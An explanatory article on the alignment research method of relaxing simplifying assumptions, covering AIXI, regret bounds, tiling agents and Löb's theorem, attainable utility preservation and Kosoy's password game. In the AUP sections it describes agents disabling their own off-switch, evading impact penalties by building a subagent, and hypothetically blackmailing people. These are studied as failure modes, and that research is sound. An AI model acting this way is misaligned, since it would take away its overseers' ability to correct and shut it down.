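# Stepwise relaxation of simplifying assumptions in theoretical AI alignment research

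## What the method is and what it starts from

Stepwise relaxation of simplifying assumptions is a method in theoretical AI alignment, the field that tries to establish mathematically when an AI system will pursue the goals its designers intend. A theorist first solves the problem in a model that leaves out much of reality, then restores the missing parts a few at a time and repairs the solution whenever it fails.

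Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, described the method in a comment on Steven Byrnes's post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021). In her description, the researcher makes as many simplifying assumptions as needed, "as long as some of the core difficulty of the problem is preserved", finds a solution that works in that model, and then starts relaxing the assumptions. She was replying to a reader who saw her work as an attempt to solve the whole problem for humans with many convenient properties and then remove those properties. Kosoy called this fairly accurate and pointed to three of her learning schemes, each requiring less of the human user than the one before.

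A simplifying assumption here is a condition that theorists impose to make a problem tractable, even though they know or suspect it is false of real systems. A toy model is a deliberately unrealistic formal model that uses such assumptions but keeps some of the real problem's difficulty.

### What the theory tries to prove

Kosoy and her colleagues want to prove theorems of the form "if certain assumptions hold, then a given AI design is aligned." *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, compares these theorems to results in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect a user whose password is easy to guess. Engineers would likewise have to check that the assumptions of a proof about an AI design hold in the machine they built, which may take physics or cognitive science as well as computer science, but they would know which assumptions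 to check. An informal argument for safety is usually a chain of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption.

A theorem guarantees nothing about a real machine that doesn't satisfy its assumptions, so much of the progress in theoretical alignment research comes from proving similar conclusions from weaker assumptions.

Kosoy focuses on agents because the danger she is concerned about comes from them. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it, and uses those models to make long-term plans. The description is deliberately broad and includes humans, since a theory of how an AI could learn human values needs some account of them.

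The theorems are about idealized agents because it is hard to prove theorems about real ones. Nobody yet has a good mathematical explanation of why deep learning works as well as it does, whereas a theorist can specify an ideal agent completely. Byrnes doubted that results about ideal agents would carry over to real systems, because the ideal agents reason by Bayes' rule and many working algorithms don't look Bayesian at all. Kosoy replied that her claim is about an algorithm's performance, and that she makes no strong claim about its internal workings. She argued that any reasonable learning algorithm must come close to optimal behaviour on average over some natural range of environments, and that deep learning systems do so too, although nobody can yet describe the right range for them. On this view, the ideal agent is a standard for judging how well real algorithms perform. It can also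 be a model for designing them. Kosoy told Petillo that engineers designed deep Q-learning, a neural-network method, by analogy with a simpler algorithm that has a mathematical theory, and that they might one day model practical systems on provably aligned toy algorithms in the same way.

### The vocabulary, in one small example

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a small environment that illustrates most of the terms this kind of theory uses. It has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The agent starts in $s_1$ and earns a reward of 1 at every step it spends there. Action $a$ keeps it in $s_1$. Action $b$ sends it to $s_2$, where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does next.

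Such an environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and usually a reward for each state. Earlier history affects what happens next only through the current state. The *reward* is the number that scores each step, here 1 or 0. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, for instance a robot with two buttons marked $a$ and $b$. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, given the current state and possibly everything it has seen before. "Always press $a$" and "toss a coin at every step" are both policies.

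To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards over time. In Kosoy's paper a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and a factor of $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1:

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the further ahead the agent looks. "Always press $a$" earns a total of 1, while "always press $b$" earns only the first reward, for a total of $1-\gamma$.

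*Regret* is the gap between an agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for the environment. The policy "always press $b$" has regret $1-(1-\gamma)=\gamma$. When the agent looks far ahead, $\gamma$ is close to 1, the worst possible regret. State $s_2$ is a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never recover the lost long-run value.

A regret bound, the usual form of guarantee in this literature, is a proof that regret stays below some level. It bears on alignment only through the choice of objective. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, the objective is to kill nobody, so a guaranteed high score guarantees that the system won't kill many people. An alignment guarantee also requires the large assumption that the reward measures what people care about.

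So far it has made no difference whether the agent knows its environment. Now suppose there is a second environment in which the two buttons have swapped roles, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. A *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before it has seen anything, say one half each. The agent then revises them using Bayes' rule. If it presses $a$ and sees that it is still in $s_1$, the probability of the second environment drops to zero, and the agent can press $a$ safely from then on.

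The first press makes this pair of environments impossible to learn. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent presses $a$ first. Its regret is then at least $(1-p)\gamma$ in the first environment and at least $p\gamma$ in the second. These bounds add up to $\gamma$, so under any policy the regret is at least $\gamma/2$ in one of the two. In this line of research, learning means that regret approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, whichever candidate environment the agent is in, but here the bound $\gamma/2$ approaches $1/2$.

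*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In the example, it holds as long as the world matches one of the two hypotheses. Suppose instead that button $a$ is harmless 99 times and springs the trap on the hundredth press. After one safe press, the agent is certain of the first hypothesis and keeps pressing. When the trap closes, both hypotheses have been refuted, so Bayes' rule can no longer give a posterior.

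### AIXI, the usual starting point

Much of this work starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI extends the agent with two hypotheses by giving it a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could generate.

The prior comes from Ray Solomonoff and turns Occam's razor into a formula, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes as

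$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu$$

Each $\nu$ is a hypothesis about the world, and $K(\nu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer. A hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI then acts, receives an observation and a reward, revises the weights by Bayes' rule, and acts again. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, and because future reward counts, it will sometimes explore just for the sake of what it may learn. Seen from the start, its policy is the one that maximizes

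$$\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $V_\nu^{\pi}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$.

AIXI is therefore optimal only in a limited sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average under this prior, but AIXI is not guaranteed to earn the most in any single environment. In the two-button example with even odds, the agent is optimal on average whichever button it presses first, yet it loses nearly everything in one of the two environments. The average also depends on the prior's weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", due to Jan Leike and Hutter, which makes the agent strongly believe that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. An agent with that belief has little reason to test it and may never come to act optimally.

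AIXI relies on several idealizations. No algorithm can compute it, even with unlimited time and memory. It assumes that the true environment is computable and therefore among the hypotheses it considers, a condition called realizability. It must be given a time horizon or a discount factor. Its goal is to maximize a reward received through its input channel, so the theory can't directly express goals about things the agent can't observe. The agent is also separate from its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and controller and can hold the entire game in mind without being part of it.

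None of this is true of a machine anyone could build, and Kosoy's agenda includes a separate research problem for most of these gaps. AIXI is also not safe. Kosoy told Petillo that it is "perfect" only in the sense of being the most powerful agent one could imagine, and that making it safe would mean giving it the right goal, which is itself a hard problem.

Theorists still start with AIXI because it is fully specified, so they can ask exact questions about it. It is an unbounded solution, meaning a procedure that would work with unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant, who use AIXI mainly for contrast, write that they feel they really understand how this kind of agent works and want to understand agents inside their environment equally well. Kosoy argues more narrowly that even an uncomputable agent is a useful toy model of how a preference for simple hypotheses combines with the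 pursuit of reward.

### Two meanings of "relax"

The word "relax" has two nearly opposite uses in this literature. When Kosoy relaxes an assumption, the problem usually gets harder, whereas Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, uses "problem relaxation" to make a problem easier. Turner recommends it to people who are stuck, because someone who tries to meet every demand on a solution to alignment at once will probably get nowhere. The advice is to drop or weaken demands until the problem is still puzzling but they can start to make progress on it. Turner reached results on the side effects of AI systems and on power-seeking in this way.

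Let a problem consist of a class of environments $E$ and a requirement $R$, and let a solution be a policy that meets $R$ in every environment in $E$. Turner's move weakens $R$ or shrinks $E$, so every solution to the old problem still solves the new one, and other policies may now qualify as well. Kosoy's move enlarges $E$. A solution must now meet $R$ in the added environments too, so the old solution may fail, and there may be no solution at all.

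From here on, "relaxing" means weakening an assumption so that a result covers more cases. Turner's move is called "simplifying a problem".

The two moves form one cycle, which the two-button example can illustrate. The first move simplifies the problem by assuming that there are no traps, so $s_2$ releases the agent after one step. The agent can then try either button and stick with the good one. At worst it loses one reward, for a regret of $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. This is about 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the simplified problem has a solution. The second move relaxes the assumption by making $s_2$ permanent again. The same policy can then lose almost all the reward, and by the earlier argument every policy has a regret of at least 0.495 in one of the two environments.

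The theorist now knows that the proof depended on the absence of traps, and that something else must take its place. Kosoy introduces an adviser who knows enough to avoid traps and to whom the agent can delegate decisions. Theorists can examine and weaken this new assumption in turn. It also seems easier to believe than a world without irreversible mistakes, at least for tasks that people already know how to do. Kosoy would repeat the process until it produces a model that has no obvious shortcomings and that nobody manages to improve.

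Turner and Kosoy both require the first step to leave some of the difficulty in place. Whether the assumption that there are no traps meets this condition depends on what one wants to study. Under this assumption, the agent still has to find out which button gives a reward, but a wrong answer is never dangerous. That may be a sensible place to begin for a general theory of learning, but it removes the problem that a theory of avoiding catastrophes is meant to address.

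## Choosing what to assume away

Alignment theorists often begin by assuming unlimited computing power. They first look for a solution under that assumption and worry about real computers later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this approach *unbounded analysis* and defends it with an example from the history of chess.

### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

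In 1836 the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess, was a sensation. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in an essay that a human operator must be hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. Since nothing fixes a chess opponent's next move in advance, Poe concluded that only a mind could respond to it.

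Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, supplied the idea that Poe lacked. A machine doesn't need to know which move the opponent will make, because it can prepare an answer to every one. The tree of possible games is finite, since a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Score each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The value of every earlier position $x$ then follows by working backwards:

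$$v(x)=\max_{m}\bigl(-v(x_m)\bigr)$$

Here $x_m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign is there because it is then the opponent's turn, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A machine that always picks the move with the highest value plays perfectly.

No real computer could finish this calculation, so Shannon also considered machines that search a smaller tree and estimate the value of unfinished games, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the tree that can't affect the choice of move.

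Poe didn't know what the gears should compute, so faster gears would not have helped him. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are in a similar position, because nobody can yet write down a program that would be a well-behaved AI even on an impossibly large computer.

### What the argument proves

The argument for unbounded analysis has four steps:

1. A program that solves a problem on a limited computer also solves it on an unlimited one, where it can leave the extra time and memory unused.
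2. If no program solves the problem on an unlimited computer, then no program solves it on a limited one.
3. Anyone who can write down a solution for a limited computer can therefore write one down for an unlimited computer, since the same program will do.
4. Anyone who can't write down a solution even for an unlimited computer can't write one down for a limited computer either.

Yudkowsky adds that people in this last position are confused about what kind of work the program has to do. This doesn't follow from the four steps, but it is plausible in Poe's case. The steps also don't show that the unbounded solution has to come first. Engineers might train a neural network that solves a problem without understanding how it does so, and they would then have the bounded and unbounded solutions at the same time.

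The converse of the argument is false, as the 47 years between Shannon and Deep Blue show, so the claim that an unbounded solution is worth having needs its own argument. John Wentworth (2020), in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, offers one based on which parts of the problem are hard. Wentworth treats computing power and data as abundant because both are growing quickly. With enough of both, a system could make the best possible predictions by applying Bayes' rule to models of low-level physics, so he treats prediction as easy. He then asks what would still go wrong with a system that predicted this well. Those failures are likely to be the hard ones, because more computing power won't remove them.

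In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth explains how to tell which requirements can safely be left until later. A requirement is "slack" if a plan made without it will be easy to adjust, and "taut" if it won't. Someone going home for Christmas can book a flight without thinking about how to get to the airport, but it would be a mistake to arrange everything else first and try to get a seat on December 22. A planner who ignores a taut requirement may have to throw away most of the plan.

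When nobody knows which requirements are taut, Wentworth suggests trying crude ideas and looking at where they fail. Suppose the aim is to put an object into orbit without a big rocket. A weather balloon or a very tall tower could lift it to the edge of space, but it would fall back down. Height is therefore the slack requirement, and the taut one is sideways speed, about 32 times the speed of sound.

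Computing power was not entirely slack in chess, since designers took decades to manage without an unlimited supply. But the programs that eventually won still searched a tree of moves, so their designers had adapted Shannon's solution rather than discarded it. Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's post about infinite computation, expects this to be common. He thinks the most efficient and comprehensible finite algorithms should tend towards some simple behaviour as their resources grow, and that the simple infinite version is often easier to find. Brute-force search, for example, is easier to think of than the way engineers train neural networks. This is a reason for optimism, but some unbounded solutions have no useful finite version.

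In the same discussion, John Maxwell objected that some failures don't occur in existing algorithms and are expected only in the limit of infinite data and computation. His example was the "malign universal prior", the worry that Solomonoff's method would give weight to hypotheses containing agents who try to manipulate its predictions. If nobody is going to build such a predictor, theorists may be spending their time on a problem they created.

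Wentworth agreed that one algorithm's failure doesn't make a problem hard. Assuming unlimited computation allows a theorist to use Solomonoff's method but doesn't require it. If some other method avoids the failure, the problem is easy, with or without the extra computation. Only a problem that nobody can solve by any method, even with unlimited resources, is a good candidate for being hard. Wentworth added that removing a limit can never make a problem harder, because every solution to the original problem is still available.

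That claim holds as long as the extra resources go only to the person solving the problem. A bank that encrypts its messages with a short key relies on thieves being unable to try every key. If the thieves also get unlimited computing power, the encryption no longer protects the messages. Theorists who specify an ideal agent usually avoid this problem by giving unlimited computing power to the agent but not to its environment.

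In alignment, however, the agent itself can be the other party. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who can describe the desired outcome only roughly, using a limited number of bits. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the described reward will cause a catastrophe. Yet the same description can be useful to a weaker agent, which can do better than people manage today if a constraint keeps its behaviour close enough to the best it could do without any description.

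Wentworth's claim still holds if the designer is free to build a weak agent on the unlimited computer, because the extra computing power takes away none of the designer's options. If the theorist instead assumes that the agent itself must be unlimited, the designer's problem may become harder, and a failure to solve it would not show that a safe limited agent is impossible to build.

### Tiling agents: when an assumption removes the problem

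Yudkowsky's main example of choosing assumptions is the *tiling agents* problem. An agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent to replace it, should want its successor to have the same goals. The successor should want the same of its own successor, and so on. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as one that "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a floor. The problem matters for safety because a safeguard is of little use if the system would choose to remove it.

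With unlimited computing power, there is an easy solution. The first agent simulates the second exactly, works out everything it will do and what will result, and builds it only if the results are good. Yudkowsky regards this as a bad unbounded solution because the first agent has to be larger than the second to simulate it. Each generation must therefore be smaller than the last, while an agent that improves itself needs each generation to be larger. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point about an agent that has to rely on a more intelligent future self, where the smaller self must check the larger one.

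Exact simulation also removes the puzzling part of the problem, because an agent that knows every move its successor will make doesn't need to trust it or reason about it in general terms. Yudkowsky responded by turning this complaint into a new requirement, the *Vingean Principle*, under which an agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. People can similarly be confident that a strong chess program will beat them without knowing its moves. Anyone who could predict every move could play just as well as the program.

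The next model had to meet this requirement. Its agents still had unlimited computing power, but they now reasoned by proof. They knew the rules of the environment, and each agent took an action only if it could prove that the action served its goal. To approve a successor that worked the same way, the first agent had to prove in advance that whatever the successor proved would be true.

A theorem of mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, stands in the way. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. The theorem states that

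$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In other words, $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. Suppose the first agent uses $T$ and trusts every proof in $T$. It could then prove that sentence for every $\varphi$, including $0=1$, and by Löb's theorem it could prove $0=1$. A consistent agent therefore can't give this kind of blanket approval to a successor as strong as itself. It can approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each successor has to be weaker than the one before, as with exact simulation.

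Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in 2013 and found two ways around it. Both use an infinite series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". According to *Embedded Agency*, agents that instead trust a successor without any reason tend to be consistent but may put off a task forever, because they can always count on doing it later.

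The model with proofs was still very unrealistic, but Yudkowsky thought it kept part of the real problem, because nobody knew how to build a tiling agent even there. He accepted that the difficulty might come from the use of logic and disappear for agents that reason with probabilities. Researchers could now ask anyone who believed this to show how. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't give a tiling theorem.

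Demski and colleagues took up that suggestion in 2025. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which picks the actions that the agent would have committed to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy $\pi$ at once. The theorem needs only the assumption that the agent's expected utility $u$ depends on outward behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}(u\mid\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl(u\mid\mathrm{eff}(\pi)\bigr)$$

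Here $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ is a policy that behaves exactly like $\pi$ but never modifies itself. Since $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ does as well as $\pi$, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with it. The theorem has the same fault as exact simulation, because a single calculation settles every action and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

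They then considered an agent that chooses each action separately. They could again give a short proof by assuming that its choices never work against each other, but this amounted to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Their last theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones. The agent now knows only that its later action will be whatever its decision rule recommends, and it doesn't need to know which action that is.

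This barely satisfies the Vingean Principle, because the agent must still value "the best action, whatever it turns out to be" at least as highly as it would if it knew the action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also allow each self-modification to change the agent's response to only one observation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated note, weakens the assumption about values. If the agent undervalues the unknown best action by at most $\varepsilon$, the advantage it sees in modifying itself is also at most $\varepsilon$, so a small mistake doesn't grow in the proof.

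Later researchers still study proof-based agents, but have replaced their unlimited search for proofs with a limited one. Others look for something weaker than proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period.

### Two warning signs

Yudkowsky concludes from the episode with exact simulation that if a paper on a confusing problem is very easy to write, its author may have assumed away the confusing part. The remedy is to say exactly what the assumption removed, add it to the list of requirements, and explain why the best current attempts fail to meet it. Demski and colleagues did much the same when they rejected their own easy theorem.

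An undefined term can also hide a difficulty. Yudkowsky imagines an early programmer whose theory of chess refers throughout to the "ideal goodness" of a move. The programmer writes the code that reads the opponent's moves and draws the board, and uses random numbers as a placeholder for goodness. The theory looks precise because it has a symbol for goodness, but when the programmer gets to that part of the code, it becomes clear that nobody knows how to write it.

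His example from alignment starts with an agent like AIXI, which has a complete specification as long as it stays separate from its environment. Now let the environment affect the agent's own machinery, so that it could drop an anvil on its head. A theorist might handle this by having the agent maximize

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{reward}\mid a)+X(a),$$

where $X(a)$ is the value of everything that action $a$ does to the agent's own processing or hardware. This looks like a small correction, but no one has explained how to compute $X$. The whole of the new problem is inside it, and there is no longer an unbounded solution.

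Writing a program would expose the gap, but a theorist can often find it sooner by trying to write instructions that an unlimited computer could follow. Shannon's search passes this test, but "Find the move with the highest ideal goodness" does not. The test relies on the theorist's judgment because nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that an ordinary programmer would notice at once can go undetected for longer.

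Neither sign is conclusive. An assumption can make a problem almost trivial and still lead somewhere, as it did for Alex Turner.

### Attainable utility preservation

In 2018 Turner was trying to design a penalty that would stop an AI from causing harmful side effects, and had nearly convinced himself that it was impossible. *Problem relaxation as a tactic* describes the dilemma. Suppose the AI could list every side effect of its actions. If the penalty covers everything that happens, the AI will try to stop other people from breaking vases. If the penalty covers only what is the AI's fault, the AI may blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that don't count as its fault.

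Turner realized that he didn't know what "impact" meant, and after an hour at a whiteboard he began trying assumptions. Unlimited computing power didn't help, and neither did a perfect model of the world. Then he supposed that someone had written down a utility function that captured everything people want, and the answer became almost obvious. An action has a negative impact if it reduces how much of that utility can still be achieved.

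This assumption should be suspicious by Yudkowsky's first test, because designers who had the true utility function could simply give it to the AI and would not need a penalty. Although the assumption removed most of the practical problem, it gave Turner a definition he had been missing, which he could try to keep when he dropped the assumption. Since nobody knows the true utility function, he proposed penalizing changes in the agent's ability to achieve many different goals.

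The result is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start with a Markov decision process whose reward function $R$ may be wrong. The designer adds some other reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, and there must be an action $\varnothing$ that does nothing. For each added reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the discounted total that the agent could earn if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did whatever was best for $R_i$. The agent is then trained on

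$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to earn the added rewards, compared with doing nothing. The denominator puts this change on a common scale, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the result is weighted.

For example, with two added rewards, the agent might be able to earn 10 of each after doing nothing, but 4 and 12 after an action worth 1 in the main task. The changes are 6 and 2, so the fraction is $8/20=0.4$. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the experiments, the penalty is about 0.27 and the action is worth 0.73. The agent will prefer any way of doing the task that earns the same reward and changes these amounts less.

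Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. They explain why with the example of an agent that is about to be switched off. If it disables the switch, it will be able to earn more of nearly every reward than if it had done nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would leave it free to resist correction.

The baseline for the penalty also had to be chosen carefully. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not intervened. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

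The experiments used five small grid worlds where the agent could cause a side effect that its reward function didn't mention. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent with a perfect model of the grid, looking nine steps ahead, avoided these side effects and also passed the two tests for perverse behaviour, including the one with the conveyor belt. The added reward functions were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, and Turner's later theorems on power-seeking came from trying to explain why. But most goals in a tiny grid depend on the same few squares, so it isn't clear whether five random rewards would be enough in a richer world.

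A version without the model disabled the off-switch because the penalty for doing so was too small. The agent would be shut down two steps later unless it acted, but it compared acting now with waiting only one step, after which it could still disable the switch. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single added reward, which gives 1 for every step at which the agent is still switched on. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is only 1. With a discount factor of 0.996, a comparison with actually being shut down would make it $1/(1-0.996)=250$, so looking further ahead fixes this case.

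Other loopholes have been harder to close. Armstrong found that an agent could evade AUP's penalty by building a second machine to do its work. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* traces this to a general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions while the other machine remains free to act. His summary of these results, *Subagents and impact measures*, concludes that this mostly defeats AUP's attempt to limit an agent's power. Relative reachability, an older method that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach, holds up better because it was meant to keep options open.

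Turner tried replacing the added rewards with the agent's own reward, so that any increase in its ability to do its main task would count as impact. This blocked some tricks, but Armstrong's objection still applied, and Turner largely agreed with his diagnosis. The weakness arose when Turner stopped assuming a known utility function. His original definition concerned how well human values could be satisfied, whereas the formula measures how well one agent could earn a set of rewards. These can differ when the agent hands its power to something else. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes the related limitation that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead puts the interests of those affected first.

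*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reports that, in practice, it is hard to choose the baseline, the measure of change and the strength of the penalty for AUP and similar methods. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, add that AUP requires optimal $Q$-values for every added reward and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They keep the form of the penalty but replace the $Q$-values with scores from a group of overseers, and they raise $\lambda$ after each observed failure and lower it when things go well.

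## Isolating one subproblem

Turner's assumption of a known utility function was useful because it left only the meaning of "impact" open. Theorists can isolate subproblems in this way systematically. Suppose a problem contains difficulties $D_1,\dots,D_n$, and that for each $D_i$ there is a simplifying assumption $A_i$ under which it doesn't arise. To isolate $D_3$, a theorist makes every assumption except $A_3$. If the resulting model is still hard, $D_3$ is hard even on its own. If the model is easy, $D_3$ may be easy too, or it may be hard only in combination with a difficulty the theorist has assumed away.

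Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, describes two ways to switch a factor off. *Omission* leaves it out of the model, as when an economist writes the demand for a good as a function of its own price and ignores all other prices. *Idealization* keeps the factor but gives it a false value, typically zero or infinity. AIXI involves both, since it has infinite computing power and no hardware. Mäki allows a theorist to distort the background factors but not the factor under study. In *Isolation Is Not Characteristic of Models*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) objects that models often idealize that factor as well. Modellers also usually postulate assumptions first and look for a connection to the world later, rather than starting with a concrete situation and stripping it down.

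AIXI fits this description, because Hutter didn't arrive at it by simplifying a real machine. Theorists had to work out afterwards what it omits.

### Kosoy's list

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five main gaps. A different assumption hides each one.

| What AIXI leaves out | The assumption that hides it |
|---|---|
| Limited computation | The agent has unlimited computing power |
| Guarantees for each particular environment | Doing well on average over the prior is enough |
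| Values about things the agent doesn't observe | The goal depends only on the agent's observations |
| The agent's ordinary place in the world | Hypotheses describe the world from the agent's point of view |
| Recognizing agents that are not ideal | The theorist already knows the agent's goal and prior, and the agent is ideal |

Kosoy deliberately leaves expected utility off the list, although critics often object that people don't maximize it. She points to the successful theories that rest on it, such as game theory and control theory. She thinks a useful objection would include a better alternative or a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. Whether an assumption counts as a gap therefore depends partly on how fruitful it has been.

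One way to deal with limited computation is to restrict the programs in Solomonoff's prior, for instance by penalizing slow ones. According to Kosoy, this typically gives an agent that a computer could run in principle but not in practice. Fast learning algorithms do exist for Markov decision processes with few states, but they assume that every mistake is reversible, usually don't favor simple hypotheses, and can't represent a complicated world. A model of 20 objects with 10 possible conditions each already has $10^{20}$ states.

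*Stringological sequence prediction I*, a later post on Kosoy's programme, acknowledges that all the programme's earlier models were either simplistic or computationally infeasible. It presents fast algorithms that make few mistakes when predicting sequences generated by a certain kind of short description. The sequences are deterministic and the predictor takes no actions, which isolates the problem of combining speed with a preference for simplicity.

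### The password game

Kosoy wants guarantees for particular environments because an agent lives in only one world, and a good average over many possible worlds may not help it there. She also observes that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and running from lions, yet humans can design rockets. This suggests to her that intelligent agents have some guarantee that extends beyond the environment that shaped them.

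Traps are the first obstacle to such a guarantee, so Kosoy assumes there are none and looks for the obstacles that remain. Her example is a terminal with a password of $n$ binary digits. The agent has two buttons, 0 and 1. After $n$ presses, the terminal either unlocks or clears the entry and lets the agent start again, so a wrong guess wastes time but does no lasting damage. Once the terminal is unlocked, the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps pressing 0, while pressing 1 restarts the game. It gets no reward while the terminal is locked.

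With 20 digits there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible passwords. An agent that tries them one by one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million presses. No learning algorithm can do better, because a wrong guess rules out only one password.

However, this environment is simple by two natural measures. One is its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, which is low because the rules have a short, fixed description and the password adds about 20 bits. The other is its *diameter* $\tau$, the longest time that someone who knows the environment would need to get from one state to another. Here $\tau$ is 39 presses: 19 to finish an attempt that began with a wrong digit, and 20 to enter the password.

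One might therefore hope for a regret bound of the form

$$\tilde O\bigl(K^\alpha\,\tau^\beta\,T^\delta\bigr),\qquad \delta<1,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, the rewards are undiscounted, and $\tilde O$ means that the bound ignores constant and logarithmic factors. Since $\delta$ is less than 1, the average regret per step would approach zero. There was some reason to expect this. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy showed that regret grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

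The password game rules out every bound of this form. Let the agent play for $T=2^n$ steps against a random password. It can complete at most $2^n/n$ attempts, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of being right, so it finds the password with probability at most $1/n$. Someone who knew the password would earn about $2^n-n$. The agent's expected regret is therefore at least about

$$\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)(2^n-n).$$

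The hoped-for bound grows only like $n^{\alpha+\beta}2^{\delta n}$, so it eventually falls far below the regret, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If all three exponents are $1/2$ and constants are ignored, the bound for 20 digits is about 29,000, while the regret is nearly a million. For 40 digits, the bound is about 59 million and the regret is more than a trillion.

Kosoy concludes that the guarantee is at fault, since no agent could satisfy it. A bound with an extra factor of $2^K$ would still hold, but it would be useless for any environment with a long description.

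Kosoy discusses two ways to repair it. In the first, Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo add the assumption that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every state. This excludes the 20-digit game, where a random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. She considers the condition too restrictive but an interesting place to start.

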